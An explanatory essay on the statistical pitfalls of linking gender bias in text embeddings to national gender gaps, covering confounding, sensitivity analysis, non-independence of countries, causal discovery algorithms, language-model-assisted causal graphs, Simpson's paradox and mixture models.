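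A researcher who adjusted for who uses Twitter would find that women earn more where language is more hostile, but the adjustment alone would create this correlation.

Restricting a sample to certain people can have the same effect as adjusting for a variable. One analysis of international survey data found that partisans who agreed more with fellow supporters about policy liked their party less. In *Counter-Intuitive Findings on Affect and Ideology Likely Reflect Collider Bias*, Young attributes this odd result to studying only partisans. People who disagree with a party's policies will usually support it only if they like it for some other reason. Supporters who disagree will therefore tend to be fond of the party, even if agreeing with a party makes people like it more.

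A sensible precaution is to use controls measured before the text was written. Language in 2018 can't have affected GDP or church attendance in 1990, so those figures can't be mediators or colliders for it. They might still be mediators for older language, if the bias persisted from one generation to the next.

### How strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be

No list of controls is complete, so another approach is to calculate how strong the missing confounders would have to be to change the conclusion. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) proposes the robustness value for this. It is the share of variation that a confounder would have to explain, both in the supposed cause and in the part of the outcome that the cause doesn't explain, to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

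In a regression with no controls it depends only on R²:

f² = R² / (1 − R²)

robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

For government words and the overall index, R² is 0.30, so f² is 0.43 and the robustness value is 0.47. A confounder would have to explain about 47% of the variation in the bias score, and 47% of the variation in the index that the score does not explain, to cancel the link. Such a confounder would have a correlation of 0.69 with the score and 0.80 with the index. The product of these is 0.55, the correlation between the score and the index.

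A confounder can be more weakly related to the bias score if it is more strongly related to the index, and vice versa, as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) points out. A confounder that explained 60% of the variance in the bias score would need to explain only 29% of the variance in the index that the score leaves unexplained. One that explained all of that remaining variance would need to explain 30% of the variance in the score. This last figure always equals the original R².

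The next table applies the formulas to four of the correlations. The last column shows how strong a confounder would have to be to make the link non-significant at the 5% level. It would have to be stronger to cancel the link completely.

| Link | R² | To cancel it | To make it non-significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government words and overall index, 99 countries | 0.30 | 47% | 36% |
| Government words and women in parliament, 99 countries | 0.16 | 35% | 21% |
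| Threat words and US pay, 51 regions | 0.51 | 62% | 51% |
| Career stereotype in subtitles and women's share of STEM graduates, 18 languages | 0.30 | 47% | 10% |

The first and last rows have the same R² and therefore the same robustness value, although one comes from 99 countries and the other from 18 languages. Cinelli and Hazlett stress that more data doesn't protect an estimate against confounding. A larger sample only narrows the margin of error. The small sample matters in the last column, where a weak confounder would be enough to make the STEM result non-significant.

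Friedman and colleagues controlled for nothing, so the confounder can be everything they left out, which makes 47% easier to reach than it would be for a single hidden variable. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett explain in *sensemakr* that the same calculation covers any number of confounders acting together, even if their effects aren't linear. In Napp's data, individualism alone explained 44% of the differences in stereotypes, and income explained 29%. Those are different scores from a different kind of text, but they make it quite plausible that wealth, schooling, religion, age and region could jointly explain 47% of the differences in how countries write about politics.

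The threat words have a better margin. Across US states, the share of conservatives explained 54% of the differences in how strict people said the norms for women were. A confounder that closely related to the tweets would fall slightly short of the 62% required on that side. But the 62% depends on an R² that word selection probably inflated. If the true R² were 0.30, the requirement would be 47% here too.

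Cinelli and Hazlett caution that informal comparisons like these can mislead. They offer a formal version, in which a researcher controls for an important variable such as income and then calculates how much an unmeasured confounder of the same strength could change the result. Anyone with Friedman and colleagues' scores could do this in an afternoon, but few researchers run such analyses. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 articles published in 2017 in three leading political science journals that tried to identify a cause without a randomised experiment, and only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

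The robustness value applies only to confounding, so even a value of 90% would not rule out an effect of the gaps on language.

### Galton's problem

All these calculations treat each country as a separate piece of evidence. In 1889 Francis Galton objected to treating societies that way. He argued that if several tribes had taken a custom from a common source, their versions were copies of one original and shouldn't count several times. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

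The statistician Gelman (2018) published on his blog a letter from Jon Baron about a study of gender gaps in mathematics that Napp had co-written. The study compared 35 countries, many of them northern European. Baron pointed out that one culture might happen to combine low inequality with an emphasis on girls' education, and that each country sharing that culture would then seem to confirm a link between the two. If the 35 countries fall into three groups of near-identical countries, the study has about three independent cases, not 35. Baron saw the same problem in comparisons of US states. He guessed that humidity correlates with the share of evangelical Christians, but only because the South is both humid and evangelical.

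A simplified calculation gives a sense of the damage. Suppose the 99 countries fall into nine regions of 11, and that region accounts for a share of the variation in the bias score and a share of the variation in the index. The effective number of independent cases is then roughly

99 / (1 + 10 × share in score × share in index)

where 10 is the number of other countries in each region. If region accounts for half the variation in both, 99 countries are worth about 28. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.55 widens from 0.39–0.67 to about 0.22–0.77. If region accounts for 80% of the variation in both, the 99 countries are worth about 13, and the interval runs from nearly zero to 0.84.

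Shares that high are common for national statistics. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) estimated how much of the variation between countries is associated with geographical closeness and how much with shared cultural ancestry. They judged ancestry by how closely related the countries' languages are. For measures of economic development and cultural values, one or the other often accounted for more than half of the variation. In one data set on women's participation in the labour force, the estimate for ancestry was 89%. Nobody seems to have estimated this for gender bias scores.

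Claessens and colleagues then checked how often researchers control for these connections. They reviewed all 4,308 cross-national analyses in 100 highly cited papers, half on economic development and half on cultural values. At least one analysis controlled for the connections in 42% of the development papers but only 8% of the values papers. Among individual analyses, the estimated shares were 5% and 1%. Recent papers were no more likely to include such controls than older ones.

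To test how much this matters, they simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other, but each had similar values in nearby or related nations. An ordinary regression should find a false link 5% of the time. It found one 77% of the time when geographic closeness accounted for 80% of the variation in both variables, and 36% of the time when shared ancestry did.

The usual remedies still left many false links. Comparing countries only within their own continent produced false links in 35% of the strongly spatial data sets, because countries on the same continent still differ in how alike they are. France, for example, is more like Spain than Finland. Adjusting for language family left false links in 32% of the data sets with strong shared ancestry. The link between wealth and stereotypes remained after Napp made both of these checks, but this is weaker evidence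 for the link than it first appears. Controlling for the average of the supposed cause among all countries within 2,000 kilometres reduced false links to 6% in the spatial data, but it also made real ones harder to detect.

Claessens and colleagues had more success with models that predict how alike each pair of countries should be from the distance between them or between their languages. When they used these models to reanalyse 12 published correlations, four of the six about economic development and two of the six about values became compatible with zero. They mostly reanalysed the simplest version of each result, without the original papers' other controls, so the reanalysis doesn't refute those papers. But Friedman and colleagues reported only the simplest version.

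English-language tweets from different countries may also be connected in ways that distance and language ancestry would not capture. People in former British colonies are more likely to tweet in English, and they inherited laws and parliaments from Britain along with the language. Twitter users also read tweets from other countries. Claessens and colleagues mention colonial history and social media as links between nations that their simulations leave out.

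### The dispute over default controls

Two criticisms followed. One came from Akaliyski who, as Claessens and colleagues summarise in their reply, argued that researchers shouldn't control for these connections by default because doing so biases the estimate in some causal models.

Controlling for geography can add bias, as a small example shows. Suppose that half the variation in countries' political language comes from their region, because neighbours share newspapers and broadcasters, and that region has no other connection with women's seats. The other half comes from something local to each country, such as a strong women's movement, which also wins women seats. Language has no effect on seats, but a regression of seats on language will find one because the movement affects both. Controlling for region removes the half of the variation in language that is unrelated to seats and leaves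 only the half that comes from the movement, so the false effect doubles.

The reply calls the commentary useful but says it misinterprets the original argument in places and overstates the concerns. The disagreement is partly about how often such cases arise. The example, in which region affects language but not seats, seems unusual because neighbouring countries tend to share religions, electoral systems and income levels as well as newspapers. For a comparison with no controls, leaving region out looks riskier than including it.

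The other criticism, made by Wolfer and Koplenig in *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*, is that Claessens and colleagues' simulations used the same table of distances to generate the data and to fit the models that came out best. The competing methods did not use the table. When Wolfer and Koplenig removed this advantage, the favoured models did no better than most of the others. Claessens and colleagues replied, in *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, that a model should contain the researcher's assumptions about how countries come to resemble one another, and that the common methods fail whether or not anyone has a better one. The second point seems right, and it matters more for readers of country correlations. Researchers know that the common methods fail, but they have no replacement they can rely on without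 knowing how the resemblance arose.

*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) makes the objection easier to apply by separating three issues that the debate had treated as one. Countries may differ in a confounder, such as wealth, that clusters geographically. They may have copied or inherited both traits, which is Galton's problem in the strict sense. Or their similarity may affect only the precision of the estimate, without biasing it. Depending on which of these applies, controlling for closeness by default can remove bias, improve precision, do nothing, reduce precision or introduce bias. The paper therefore advises researchers to draw up a causal model before choosing a control.

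The causal model behind the correlation between government words and gender gaps is in doubt, so it would be reasonable to report the correlation with and without an adjustment for closeness between countries, and to state what each version assumes. The simplest of Claessens and colleagues' spatial models requires only each country's latitude and longitude. If the correlation stayed near 0.55 after the adjustment, geographic clustering would become a much less likely explanation. If it fell to 0.2, readers would have to decide whether the adjustment had removed a confounder or part of the effect. Gelman suggests another useful check, analyzing differences between countries within each group separately from differences between groups.

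### From places to people

The idea that threatened masculinity explains the link between threat words and pay is about individual men, but the data are about states. Inferring a relationship among individuals from one among groups is known as the ecological fallacy.

Two hypothetical states each have 100 working women. Some of the women often post about feeling threatened. Men earn $1,200 a week in both states.

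| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Women who often post about threats | 20, earning $1,100 | 60, earning $800 |
| Other women | 80, earning $1,000 | 40, earning $700 |
| Average for women | $1,020 | $760 |
| Women's pay relative to men's | 85% | 63% |

State B has more posts about threats and a much wider pay gap. But in both states, the women who post about threats earn $100 more than the others, perhaps because they have office jobs that leave them time to post. Women in State B earn little for some other reason, such as a large mining industry that employs mostly men. Anyone who saw only the state averages might wrongly conclude that women who feel threatened earn less.

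A link can be far weaker across people than across places, even when it has the same direction. In Qin and colleagues' survey, the state where people lived accounted for only 5% of the variation in their answers about how strictly society treats women, and the rest was between people in the same state. The state averages were still very reliable (0.94), because each came from about 300 people. Similarly, in *Normative modernization, social integration, and collective wellbeing*, which uses international survey data, the country accounted for between 7% and 13% of the variation in people's answers.

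Suppose differences between states account for 5% of the variation in each of two traits, the state averages correlate at 0.71, and the traits are unrelated among people in the same state. The correlation across all individuals is 0.71 × 0.05, or about 0.04. Averaging by state removes most of the differences between people, and the differences that remain can be strongly correlated even though they are a small part of the total variation.

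The difference between country data and data on individuals matters only when the claim is about individuals. A law that reserves seats in parliament for women applies to a whole country, so country data are suitable for studying its effect. The same would be true if biased language shaped attitudes across a country and made parties reluctant to nominate women. But if the claim is that men who write about women in a certain way also pay them less, a researcher needs data on what individual employers write and what they pay.

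## Bayesian networks and the direction of influence

At the end of their 2019 paper, Friedman and colleagues wrote that they believed adding more data and causal models, such as Dirichlet mixture models and Bayesian networks, would improve both interpretation and accuracy. They repeated the suggestion in 2020 and wrote that they planned to develop causal models next. They didn't specify in either paper which variables such a model would include or which way its arrows would point.

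The group doesn't seem to have published a Bayesian network since, and nobody else seems to have fitted one to embedding bias and gender gaps. What such a network could show depends mostly on whether a researcher draws the arrows and uses the network to estimate the size of an effect, or a program tries to learn the arrows from the data.

### Multiplying probabilities along a diagram

A Bayesian network consists of a diagram without loops and a set of probabilities for each variable. The probabilities depend only on the variable's parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing straight to it. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, give the rule that ties these together:

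P(all variables) = product over the variables of P(variable | its parents)

In the earlier example of 100 invented countries, development affects both language and the gender gap, and language affects nothing. Development has no parents, and it is the only parent of the other two. The share of countries that are highly developed and have both female-leaning language and a small gap is therefore

P(highly developed) × P(female-leaning | highly developed) × P(small gap | highly developed) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28

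which matches the 28 countries in the original table. Breaking the calculation up like this saves a great deal of data when there are many variables. A full table for ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,023 separate probabilities, but a network in which no variable has more than two parents needs at most 40.

Multiplying the conditional probabilities does not make the arrows causal. A network can describe which variables are associated, and predict a missing gender-gap figure from the others, even if every arrow points from effect to cause.

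### Estimating an effect when the researcher draws the diagram

A 2022 Carnegie Mellon University lecture has a diagram of this kind for the income gap between women and men, with hours worked, education, occupation and location as the other variables. The direction of influence between sex and occupation is obvious, since a person's occupation doesn't determine their sex. But a researcher has to assume a direction between a country's language and its gender gap, because it isn't obvious which influences the other.

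Given a diagram, a researcher can extend the earlier calculation for development to any set of variables z, using the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Here x is the kind of language and y is the size of the gap. The formula holds under three conditions:

- z contains nothing that language affects.
- z blocks every path between language and the gap that begins with an arrow into language.
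- Both kinds of language occur at every level of z.

The last condition is hard to meet with countries. Suppose a researcher adjusts for the six candidate confounders from the previous section and splits each into high and low. That makes 64 combinations for 99 countries, or about 1.5 countries per combination. Most combinations will have countries with only one kind of language or no countries at all, so the researcher has to estimate the missing comparisons with a regression equation and assume that its form is correct.

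The other two conditions depend on the diagram, and a different diagram can give a different answer. In the invented countries, adjusting for development gives an effect of zero, which is correct if development is a common cause. If development were a mediator, the correct answer would be the unadjusted difference of 24 percentage points.

Averin and colleagues note that researchers can test whether the independences a diagram implies hold in the data. If development were the only connection between language and the gap, the two would be uncorrelated among equally developed countries. The previous section gave a partial correlation of roughly 0.36 for government words after controlling for income, which would count against that diagram. But it wouldn't show what the diagram was missing, which could be an effect in either direction, another common cause or a better measure of development.

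### Diagrams that no amount of data can separate

A program would have to learn the diagram itself to find out which way the arrows point. The invented countries show why this is difficult. The table applies the multiplication rule to three diagrams, using probabilities from the same 100 countries.

| Diagram | Highly developed, female-leaning, small gap | Effect of language on the gap |
|---|---|---|
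| language ← development → gap | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28 | none |
| language → development → gap | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 24 points |
| gap → development → language | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28 | none |

The shares for every other combination of the three variables also match. All three diagrams imply that language and the gap are related overall but unrelated among equally developed countries, and they imply nothing else that data could test. Statisticians call such diagrams Markov equivalent. Data from more countries wouldn't show which diagram is right, because all three would fit the new data equally well.

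Only a collider would produce the opposite pattern of correlations from the other diagrams. If language and the gap both affected development and had no other connection, they would be unrelated overall but related among equally developed countries. We can already rule out that diagram because government words and the overall gender gap index correlate at 0.55.

A more useful collider would be language → gap ← development. If language and development were unrelated but each was related to the gap, a program could determine that both arrows point into the gap, as long as there were no hidden causes. But Napp's stereotype scores correlated at 0.54 with income, so political language may well be related to development too.

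Three variables allow 25 diagrams, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. Only the three colliders and the diagram with no arrows are alone in their class. If all three variables are directly linked, there are six possible diagrams, and data can't distinguish between them.

### The PC algorithm

The best-known program for learning diagrams is the PC algorithm, which takes its name from its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. With three variables it works like this:

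1. It links every pair of variables.
2. It deletes the link between any two that are uncorrelated.
3. It deletes the link between any two that become uncorrelated after controlling for the third.
4. If two unlinked variables are both linked to the third, it checks how it separated them. If it didn't need to control for the third variable, that variable is a collider, and the algorithm draws both arrows into it.
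5. It draws any further arrow whose reversal would create a new collider or a loop.

In the invented countries, the correlation between language and the gap disappears when the algorithm controls for development. The algorithm therefore deletes the link between them and returns language – development – gap. It correctly leaves out arrowheads, because the data do not determine the direction of either link.

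Suppose that across real countries, the government-word score correlates at 0.6 with development and at 0.55 with the gender gap index, and the index correlates at 0.5 with development. Controlling for the third variable each time leaves correlations of 0.45 between the score and development, 0.36 between the score and the index, and 0.25 between the index and development. None of these is zero, so with enough countries the algorithm keeps all three links and draws no arrows.

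Even this limited output depends on several assumptions. There must be no loops and no hidden common causes, and the statistical tests must give correct results. The data must also satisfy faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the diagram implies it. Faithfulness fails when effects cancel exactly. For example, wealth might narrow a gender gap by bringing women into paid work and widen it by strengthening stereotypes. If the two effects were equally strong, wealth and the gap would be uncorrelated, and the algorithm would remove the link between them even though wealth affects the gap in two ways.

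### Hidden common causes

The assumption of no hidden common causes is the least believable for countries. If individualism affects both language and the gender gap but the researcher leaves it out, the PC algorithm will link the two directly. It may do the same even if the researcher includes every common cause but measures one badly.

A related program, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), allows for hidden causes. It starts the same way, runs additional tests, and then marks each end of every link separately. An arrowhead means that the variable at that end doesn't cause the other, and a tail means that it does. A circle means the tests can't determine which. Arrowheads at both ends mean that neither variable causes the other, so a hidden cause must connect them. With language, development and the gap all linked to one another, FCI would put a circle at every end, so its diagram would not show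 which variables influence which.

FCI can identify a cause in favourable circumstances. Suppose a researcher also records whether each country's main news agency has a style guide on gendered words and how much of its Twitter traffic is about sport. If these two variables are unrelated, both affect the language score, and both stop being correlated with the gap once the researcher controls for language, FCI would draw an arrow from language to the gap. A hidden cause of both language and the gap would make language a collider, so controlling for it would leave the style guides and sport correlated with the gap.

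This would be evidence about direction, but both extra variables would have to affect language strongly. The score would also have to be nearly free of measurement error, because controlling for a noisy score doesn't fully remove the correlations that run through language. Friedman and colleagues' data include no such extra variables.

### Too few countries

The PC algorithm deletes a link whenever a test fails to detect a correlation. Averin and colleagues give the usual test for a partial correlation. With n cases and k controls, a result is significant at the 5% level if

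|r| > tanh(1.96 / √(n − k − 3))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which hardly changes small numbers. With one control, the smallest detectable correlation is 0.20 for 99 countries, 0.28 for 51 US regions and 0.40 for 25 languages. A true partial correlation of 0.3 would go undetected about 15% of the time with 99 cases, 44% with 51 and 71% with 25.

The algorithm removes a link when a test result is non-significant, and its later steps rely on that removal, although in most research such a result leaves the question open. The next table shows what the algorithm would produce from the same three correlations (0.6, 0.5 and 0.55) in samples of different sizes.

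| Cases | Links the algorithm keeps | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | All three | Everything is connected, directions unknown |
| 51 | Language–development, language–gap | Development is related to the gap only through language |
| 25 | Language–development | The gap has no connection to either |

The conclusion from 51 cases would come entirely from a lack of data, though it would look like a discovery about the importance of language. The conclusion from 25 cases is absurd, because the gap still correlates at 0.5 or more with both other variables.

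Small samples can also produce false arrows. Suppose development is a common cause that correlates at 0.4 with both language and the gap, which have no other connection. The correlation between language and the gap is then 0.16. With 99 countries, the test will miss it about 65% of the time. When that happens, the algorithm will usually draw language and the gap as independent causes of development, with both arrows backwards. A psychology tutorial, *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, warns that a single incorrect test can affect the entire structure.

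Correlations near the limit are common. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, calculated how often a diagram with randomly chosen arrow strengths contains a real relation that is too weak to detect. For a limit of 0.20, their formulas give at least 36% for a chain of three variables and at least 59% when all three are directly linked. They also simulated ten-variable diagrams with an average of two neighbours per variable, and about 90% of these contained a relation weaker than 0.01. Detecting a correlation that small takes roughly 38,000 cases, and there are only about 200 countries.

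*AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) describes how researchers have tried to get around the problem by limiting how many variables a program controls for at once, or by splitting a large diagram into smaller ones. These methods make better use of small samples when there are many variables, but they do little for a diagram of three variables, which is already small and needs only one control at a time. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) argues that, without substantial background knowledge, reliable inference nearly requires the strength of every real relation to be well above zero, which is a demanding condition with a few dozen countries.

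### Loops and neighbouring countries

If language and gender gaps reinforce each other, the diagram needs separate variables for each period, which makes it a dynamic Bayesian network. Language in 2016 can then affect women's seats in 2020, while seats in 2016 affect language in 2020.

Dates help a lot in working out the direction of influence, since nothing in 2020 can affect anything in 2016. But Friedman and colleagues' tweets all come from 2018, so no program could learn a loop from them. A few more years of tweets wouldn't add much, because women's share of seats changes mainly at elections. Hidden causes would remain a problem even with dates. A women's movement might change how people write one year and who wins seats a few years later, which would look like an effect of language.

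Teaching slides for bnlearn, a program that many researchers use to learn networks, list independent cases as another requirement. Neighbouring countries aren't independent. If regional similarity means that 99 countries provide only about as much information as 28 independent ones, as in the earlier calculation, the threshold for keeping a link should be a partial correlation of about 0.38 instead of 0.20. Treating all 99 countries as independent would keep links that reflect only which region a country is in. The slides also rule out variables that are calculated from one another, so a researcher couldn't include women's share of parliament and ministries alongside the political index that the World Economic Forum computes from them.

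### Directions from outside the data

*Network Learning Approaches to study World Happiness* (2020) describes a network fitted to comparable data, national happiness statistics. The program changed one arrow at a time and kept changes that improved a score, which rewards fit and penalises extra arrows. The researchers repeated this on 10,000 resampled versions of the data. Repetition shows whether a link depends on a handful of countries, but it provides little evidence of the link's direction. Equivalent diagrams get the same score, so a program that breaks ties the same way each time could draw the same arbitrary arrow in every run.

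*Learning to Address Health Inequality in the United States* (2018) describes a similar network, built from 1,001 resampled data sets by majority vote on each arrow. The researchers allowed no arrows into the variables for state, county and metropolitan area, because earlier research had shown that state policy affects health inequality. Even so, they wrote that the learned structure was suitable for probabilistic reasoning but not for causal inference.

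A researcher could apply the same restriction to the US pay data by forbidding arrows from the 2018 tweets to the 2016 pay figures. If tweets and pay were still linked, a program that assumed no hidden causes would have to draw the arrow from pay to language. That arrow would be a poor reason to believe that pay affects language, because the tweets are only a stand-in for earlier language.

The closest study of language, *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023), is about whether the gender a language assigns to inanimate nouns affects how people use those nouns, and it doesn't cover gender gaps.

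The shape of the data can sometimes indicate direction too. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) treats methods based on this idea as a separate family. Suppose language affects the gap along a straight line, and the other influences on the gap don't follow a bell curve. If a researcher predicts the gap from language, the errors will be unrelated to language. If the researcher predicts language from the gap, the errors will depend on the gap, for example by being smaller at its extremes. If language and the other influences both follow bell curves, the errors will be unrelated to the predictor in either direction. This method can distinguish between diagrams that are Markov equivalent, but its basic version assumes no hidden common causes, and detecting a subtle pattern in the errors takes more data than detecting a correlation.

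### Language models as a source of arrows

Researchers have recently turned to language models for the missing knowledge. According to *KG-SoftMAP* (2026), they have used the models to draw whole diagrams, refine the output of other programs, and supply starting probabilities for arrows.

In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) tested the approach on 26 published networks from fields such as medicine and ecology. They generated 10,000 artificial cases from each network and ran three learning programs on the cases. They also gave three small language models disguised variable names, sometimes with descriptions, and asked them to propose arrows between the variables.

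| | Learning programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| True arrows detected | 80% | 60% |
| Detected arrows with the right direction | 77% | 96% |

Combining the two produced a more accurate diagram than the better source alone in 22 of the 26 networks. This is encouraging because data on countries can't show the direction of influence. But the artificial data had no hidden causes or measurement errors, and it included about 100 times as many cases as Friedman and colleagues had countries. The language models' mistakes are also worrying. Of the false arrows they proposed, 30% joined variables that only shared a common cause, and a common cause is the main alternative explanation for the link between language and gender gaps. Another 31% joined a cause to something it affected only indirectly. More capable models may make fewer of these mistakes.

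When language models suggest how variables influence each other, they rely on recognising what the variables mean. In *PRCD-MAP* (2026), their suggestions improved accuracy by 0.067 for air-quality data and 0.089 for medical data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For traffic data with anonymous variables, the gain was 0.002. A model asked about "gender bias in language" and "women in parliament" would therefore draw on what people have written about those subjects, including the papers whose correlations are in dispute. Its answer would be some indication of prevailing opinion, but not new evidence.

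Asking a model repeatedly doesn't solve this. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) used only constraints that a model gave in all five runs to choose directions among equivalent diagrams. That removes random errors, but a belief that is common in the training text will appear in all five runs. Ruling arrows out seems safer. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that specifying links for the PC algorithm to exclude reduced false arrows without losing true ones. For countries, some exclusions are uncontroversial, such as any arrow from today's tweets to a country's colonial history.

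The method in *KG-SoftMAP* treats suggested arrows as starting probabilities that data can overrule. This works for deciding whether two variables are linked, but not for choosing between equivalent diagrams, because the data fit them equally well. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that language affects the gap through development and 20% confident that development is a common cause of language and the gap. Data from every country would not change those percentages.

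## Mixture models and differences between groups of countries

Besides Bayesian networks, Friedman and colleagues suggested Dirichlet mixture models, which sort cases into groups without predefined categories. Groups matter here because a correlation across 99 countries can disappear or reverse among similar countries.

### Simpson's paradox

A treatment can be associated with higher recovery rates among men and among women, yet have no association with recovery in the combined group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, Pearson and Yule pointed out such cases in 1899 and 1903, but the phenomenon takes its name from a 1951 paper by Simpson.

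*The GAB-A*, which presents a questionnaire on gender stereotypes for adolescents, gives a real example. Across the whole sample, adolescents who agreed more with stereotypes reported less distress (r = −0.149). Among boys alone, those who agreed more reported slightly more distress (r = 0.066), and among girls the link was weak or absent. The overall correlation reflected a difference between boys and girls rather than a benefit of believing in stereotypes.

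Differences between groups of countries could produce the main correlations in the Twitter studies in the same way. Suppose there are two equally large groups of countries. In the first, the bias score and the gender gap index both average 0, and in the second they both average 2. Within each group, both variables have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated.

Across all the countries, both variables average 1, so each group's average is 1 away from the overall average. That adds 1 to the variance of each variable, which was already 1 within the groups, for a total of 2. The covariance is 1, all of it from the difference between the groups. So

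r = 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5

and R² is 0.25. Friedman and colleagues reported 0.28 for government words and political empowerment, and 0.30 for government words and the overall index.

With any number of groups, the overall correlation combines a correlation between the group averages with a correlation inside the groups:

overall r = r_between × √(B_x × B_y) + r_within × √[(1 − B_x) × (1 − B_y)]

B_x and B_y are the shares of the variation in x and y that lie between groups. If both shares are one half, as in the example, the overall correlation is the average of the between-group and within-group correlations.

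| Between group averages | Inside groups | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

A researcher who knows only the overall correlation can't tell the first three rows apart. In the last row, the overall correlation is positive even though the correlation within the groups is negative.

### The gender-equality paradox

Several studies have found that women and men differ more in personality, interests and choice of academic subject in countries with more gender equality. Some researchers explain this "gender-equality paradox" by arguing that equality frees people to follow innate preferences. Napp argues that stereotypes are probably part of the explanation, because stereotypes in text are also stronger in more equal countries.

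Berggren and Bergh (2025), in *Simpson's gender-equality paradox*, tested whether the pattern holds among culturally similar countries by reanalysing data from several of the earlier studies and adding new analyses. In total, the analyses covered millions of participants from more than 130 countries, according to Uppsala University's *Western standards behind the gender-equality paradox* (2025).

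Asterisk's *The gender equality paradox that wasn't* describes how Berggren and Bergh divided the world into seven clusters: the Germanic or Protestant West, the Catholic West, Orthodox Europe, Asia, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Muslim countries of the Middle East. They then controlled for cluster, so that they compared Sweden with Norway instead of with Iran. The link between equality and larger gender differences became non-significant in six data sets and reversed in one. When they looked only at the Germanic or Protestant West, split into five language regions, more equal countries had smaller gender differences in all three personality data sets. The other four data sets showed no reliable link.

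Losing significance is weak evidence by itself, because comparing countries within seven clusters leaves less variation. The reversals are harder to explain that way. Berggren and Bergh also found that almost any variable that is higher in the West predicts gender differences about as well as equality does, and they invented explanations such as cold weather to illustrate this. The original correlation therefore gives little reason to single out equality.

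Measurement quality may also explain part of the pattern. Psychologists designed many of the questionnaires in Western countries, and answers tend to be less consistent elsewhere. Random error multiplies a standardised gender difference by the square root of the measure's reliability. If women and men truly differ by 0.5 standard deviations everywhere, the measured difference will be 0.45 where the reliability is 0.8 and 0.35 where it is 0.5. According to Asterisk, controlling for data quality alone reduced the link between gender differences and equality by 80% on average.

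Equality could still have an effect. If it is part of what makes the Protestant West distinctive, controlling for cluster removes some of that effect along with the confounding. Berggren claims only that there is no strong evidence for the paradox.

There is also evidence that the broad pattern between countries is real. Herlitz, Hönig and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox*, reviewed 54 articles and reanalysed 27 meta-analyses and large studies. Sex differences in personality, verbal ability, episodic memory and negative emotions were larger in countries with better living conditions, while those in mathematics, sexual behaviour and partner preferences were smaller. These patterns can hold across the world even if they disappear among similar countries.

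### What this implies for stereotypes in text

The same objection applies to the link between stereotypes in text and national equality. In Napp's data, the combined stereotype score averaged twice as large in the languages of OECD countries, which are mostly rich, as in those of other countries. This difference can produce a correlation between the score and anything else that is higher in the OECD, including equality.

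Translation could produce such a jump without any difference in stereotypes. The word lists come from an American test, and the score is an average over their words. If half the career words and half the family words lost their intended meaning in translation and had no gender association, the score would halve.

Napp's study predates Berggren and Bergh's by two years, but several of its checks address this objection. The links with income and individualism remained with controls for continent and language family. They were about as strong among OECD countries alone, so the difference between the OECD and the rest of the world can't be the whole explanation. Translating the words with ChatGPT instead of Google Translate didn't change the results.

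But these groupings miss the distinctions between Berggren and Bergh's seven clusters that matter most. Controlling for continent puts Sweden, Italy and Ukraine together, while the seven clusters separate them. Language family puts English with Bengali because both are Indo-European. The OECD includes Protestant, Catholic and Asian countries, so cultural clusters could still produce a correlation within it. The checks also cover only income and individualism, not the weaker link with equality. Nobody seems to have tested the embedding scores with the seven clusters.

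A separate criticism of the paradox is also relevant to bias scores. The University of Helsinki's *Refuting the gender-equality paradox* describes work by Ilmarinen and Lönnqvist, who reanalysed 15 variables from three studies that had subtracted one sex's average from the other's in each country. Women's and men's averages tend to rise and fall together across countries, so the difference varies little, and a tiny shift in it can look large. For example, if the two averages correlate at 0.95 across countries, and equality correlates at 0.05 with the men's average and −0.05 with the women's, equality will correlate at 0.32 with the difference.

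Axis projection and the WEAT are also difference scores. Napp partly addressed this by scoring male and female words separately. For each standard deviation increase in a country's individualism, female words in Wikipedia were 0.43 standard deviations closer to family words relative to career words. Male words showed no reliable change. Subtracting male from female scores therefore didn't create the link with individualism, although each separate score is still a difference between career and family words.

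### How a mixture model finds groups

Berggren and Bergh had to decide where each country belonged, and some countries are hard to place. The Philippines is in Asia but mostly Catholic, for example. A mixture model estimates the groups from the data instead. A finite mixture assumes a fixed number of groups, each with its own pattern:

p(x, y) = sum over groups k of π_k × p_k(x, y)

Here x is the bias score, y is the gender gap index, π_k is the share of countries in group k, and p_k describes how the two variables are distributed in that group, often as a two-dimensional bell curve. The program estimates all of these together. It also calculates the probability that each country belongs to each group:

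P(group k | x, y) = π_k × p_k(x, y) / p(x, y)

In the example with averages of 0 and 2, a country that scores 1.5 on both variables has an 88% chance of belonging to the second group. A country that scores 1 on both is equally likely to belong to either group.

Keeping these probabilities is better than assigning each country to its likelier group. Assignment would misplace about 8% of the countries in the example. It would also be a collider, because both variables influence it: a country with a low bias score would need a high index to be placed in the second group. This would create a correlation of about −0.11 within the assigned groups, although the true within-group correlation is zero.

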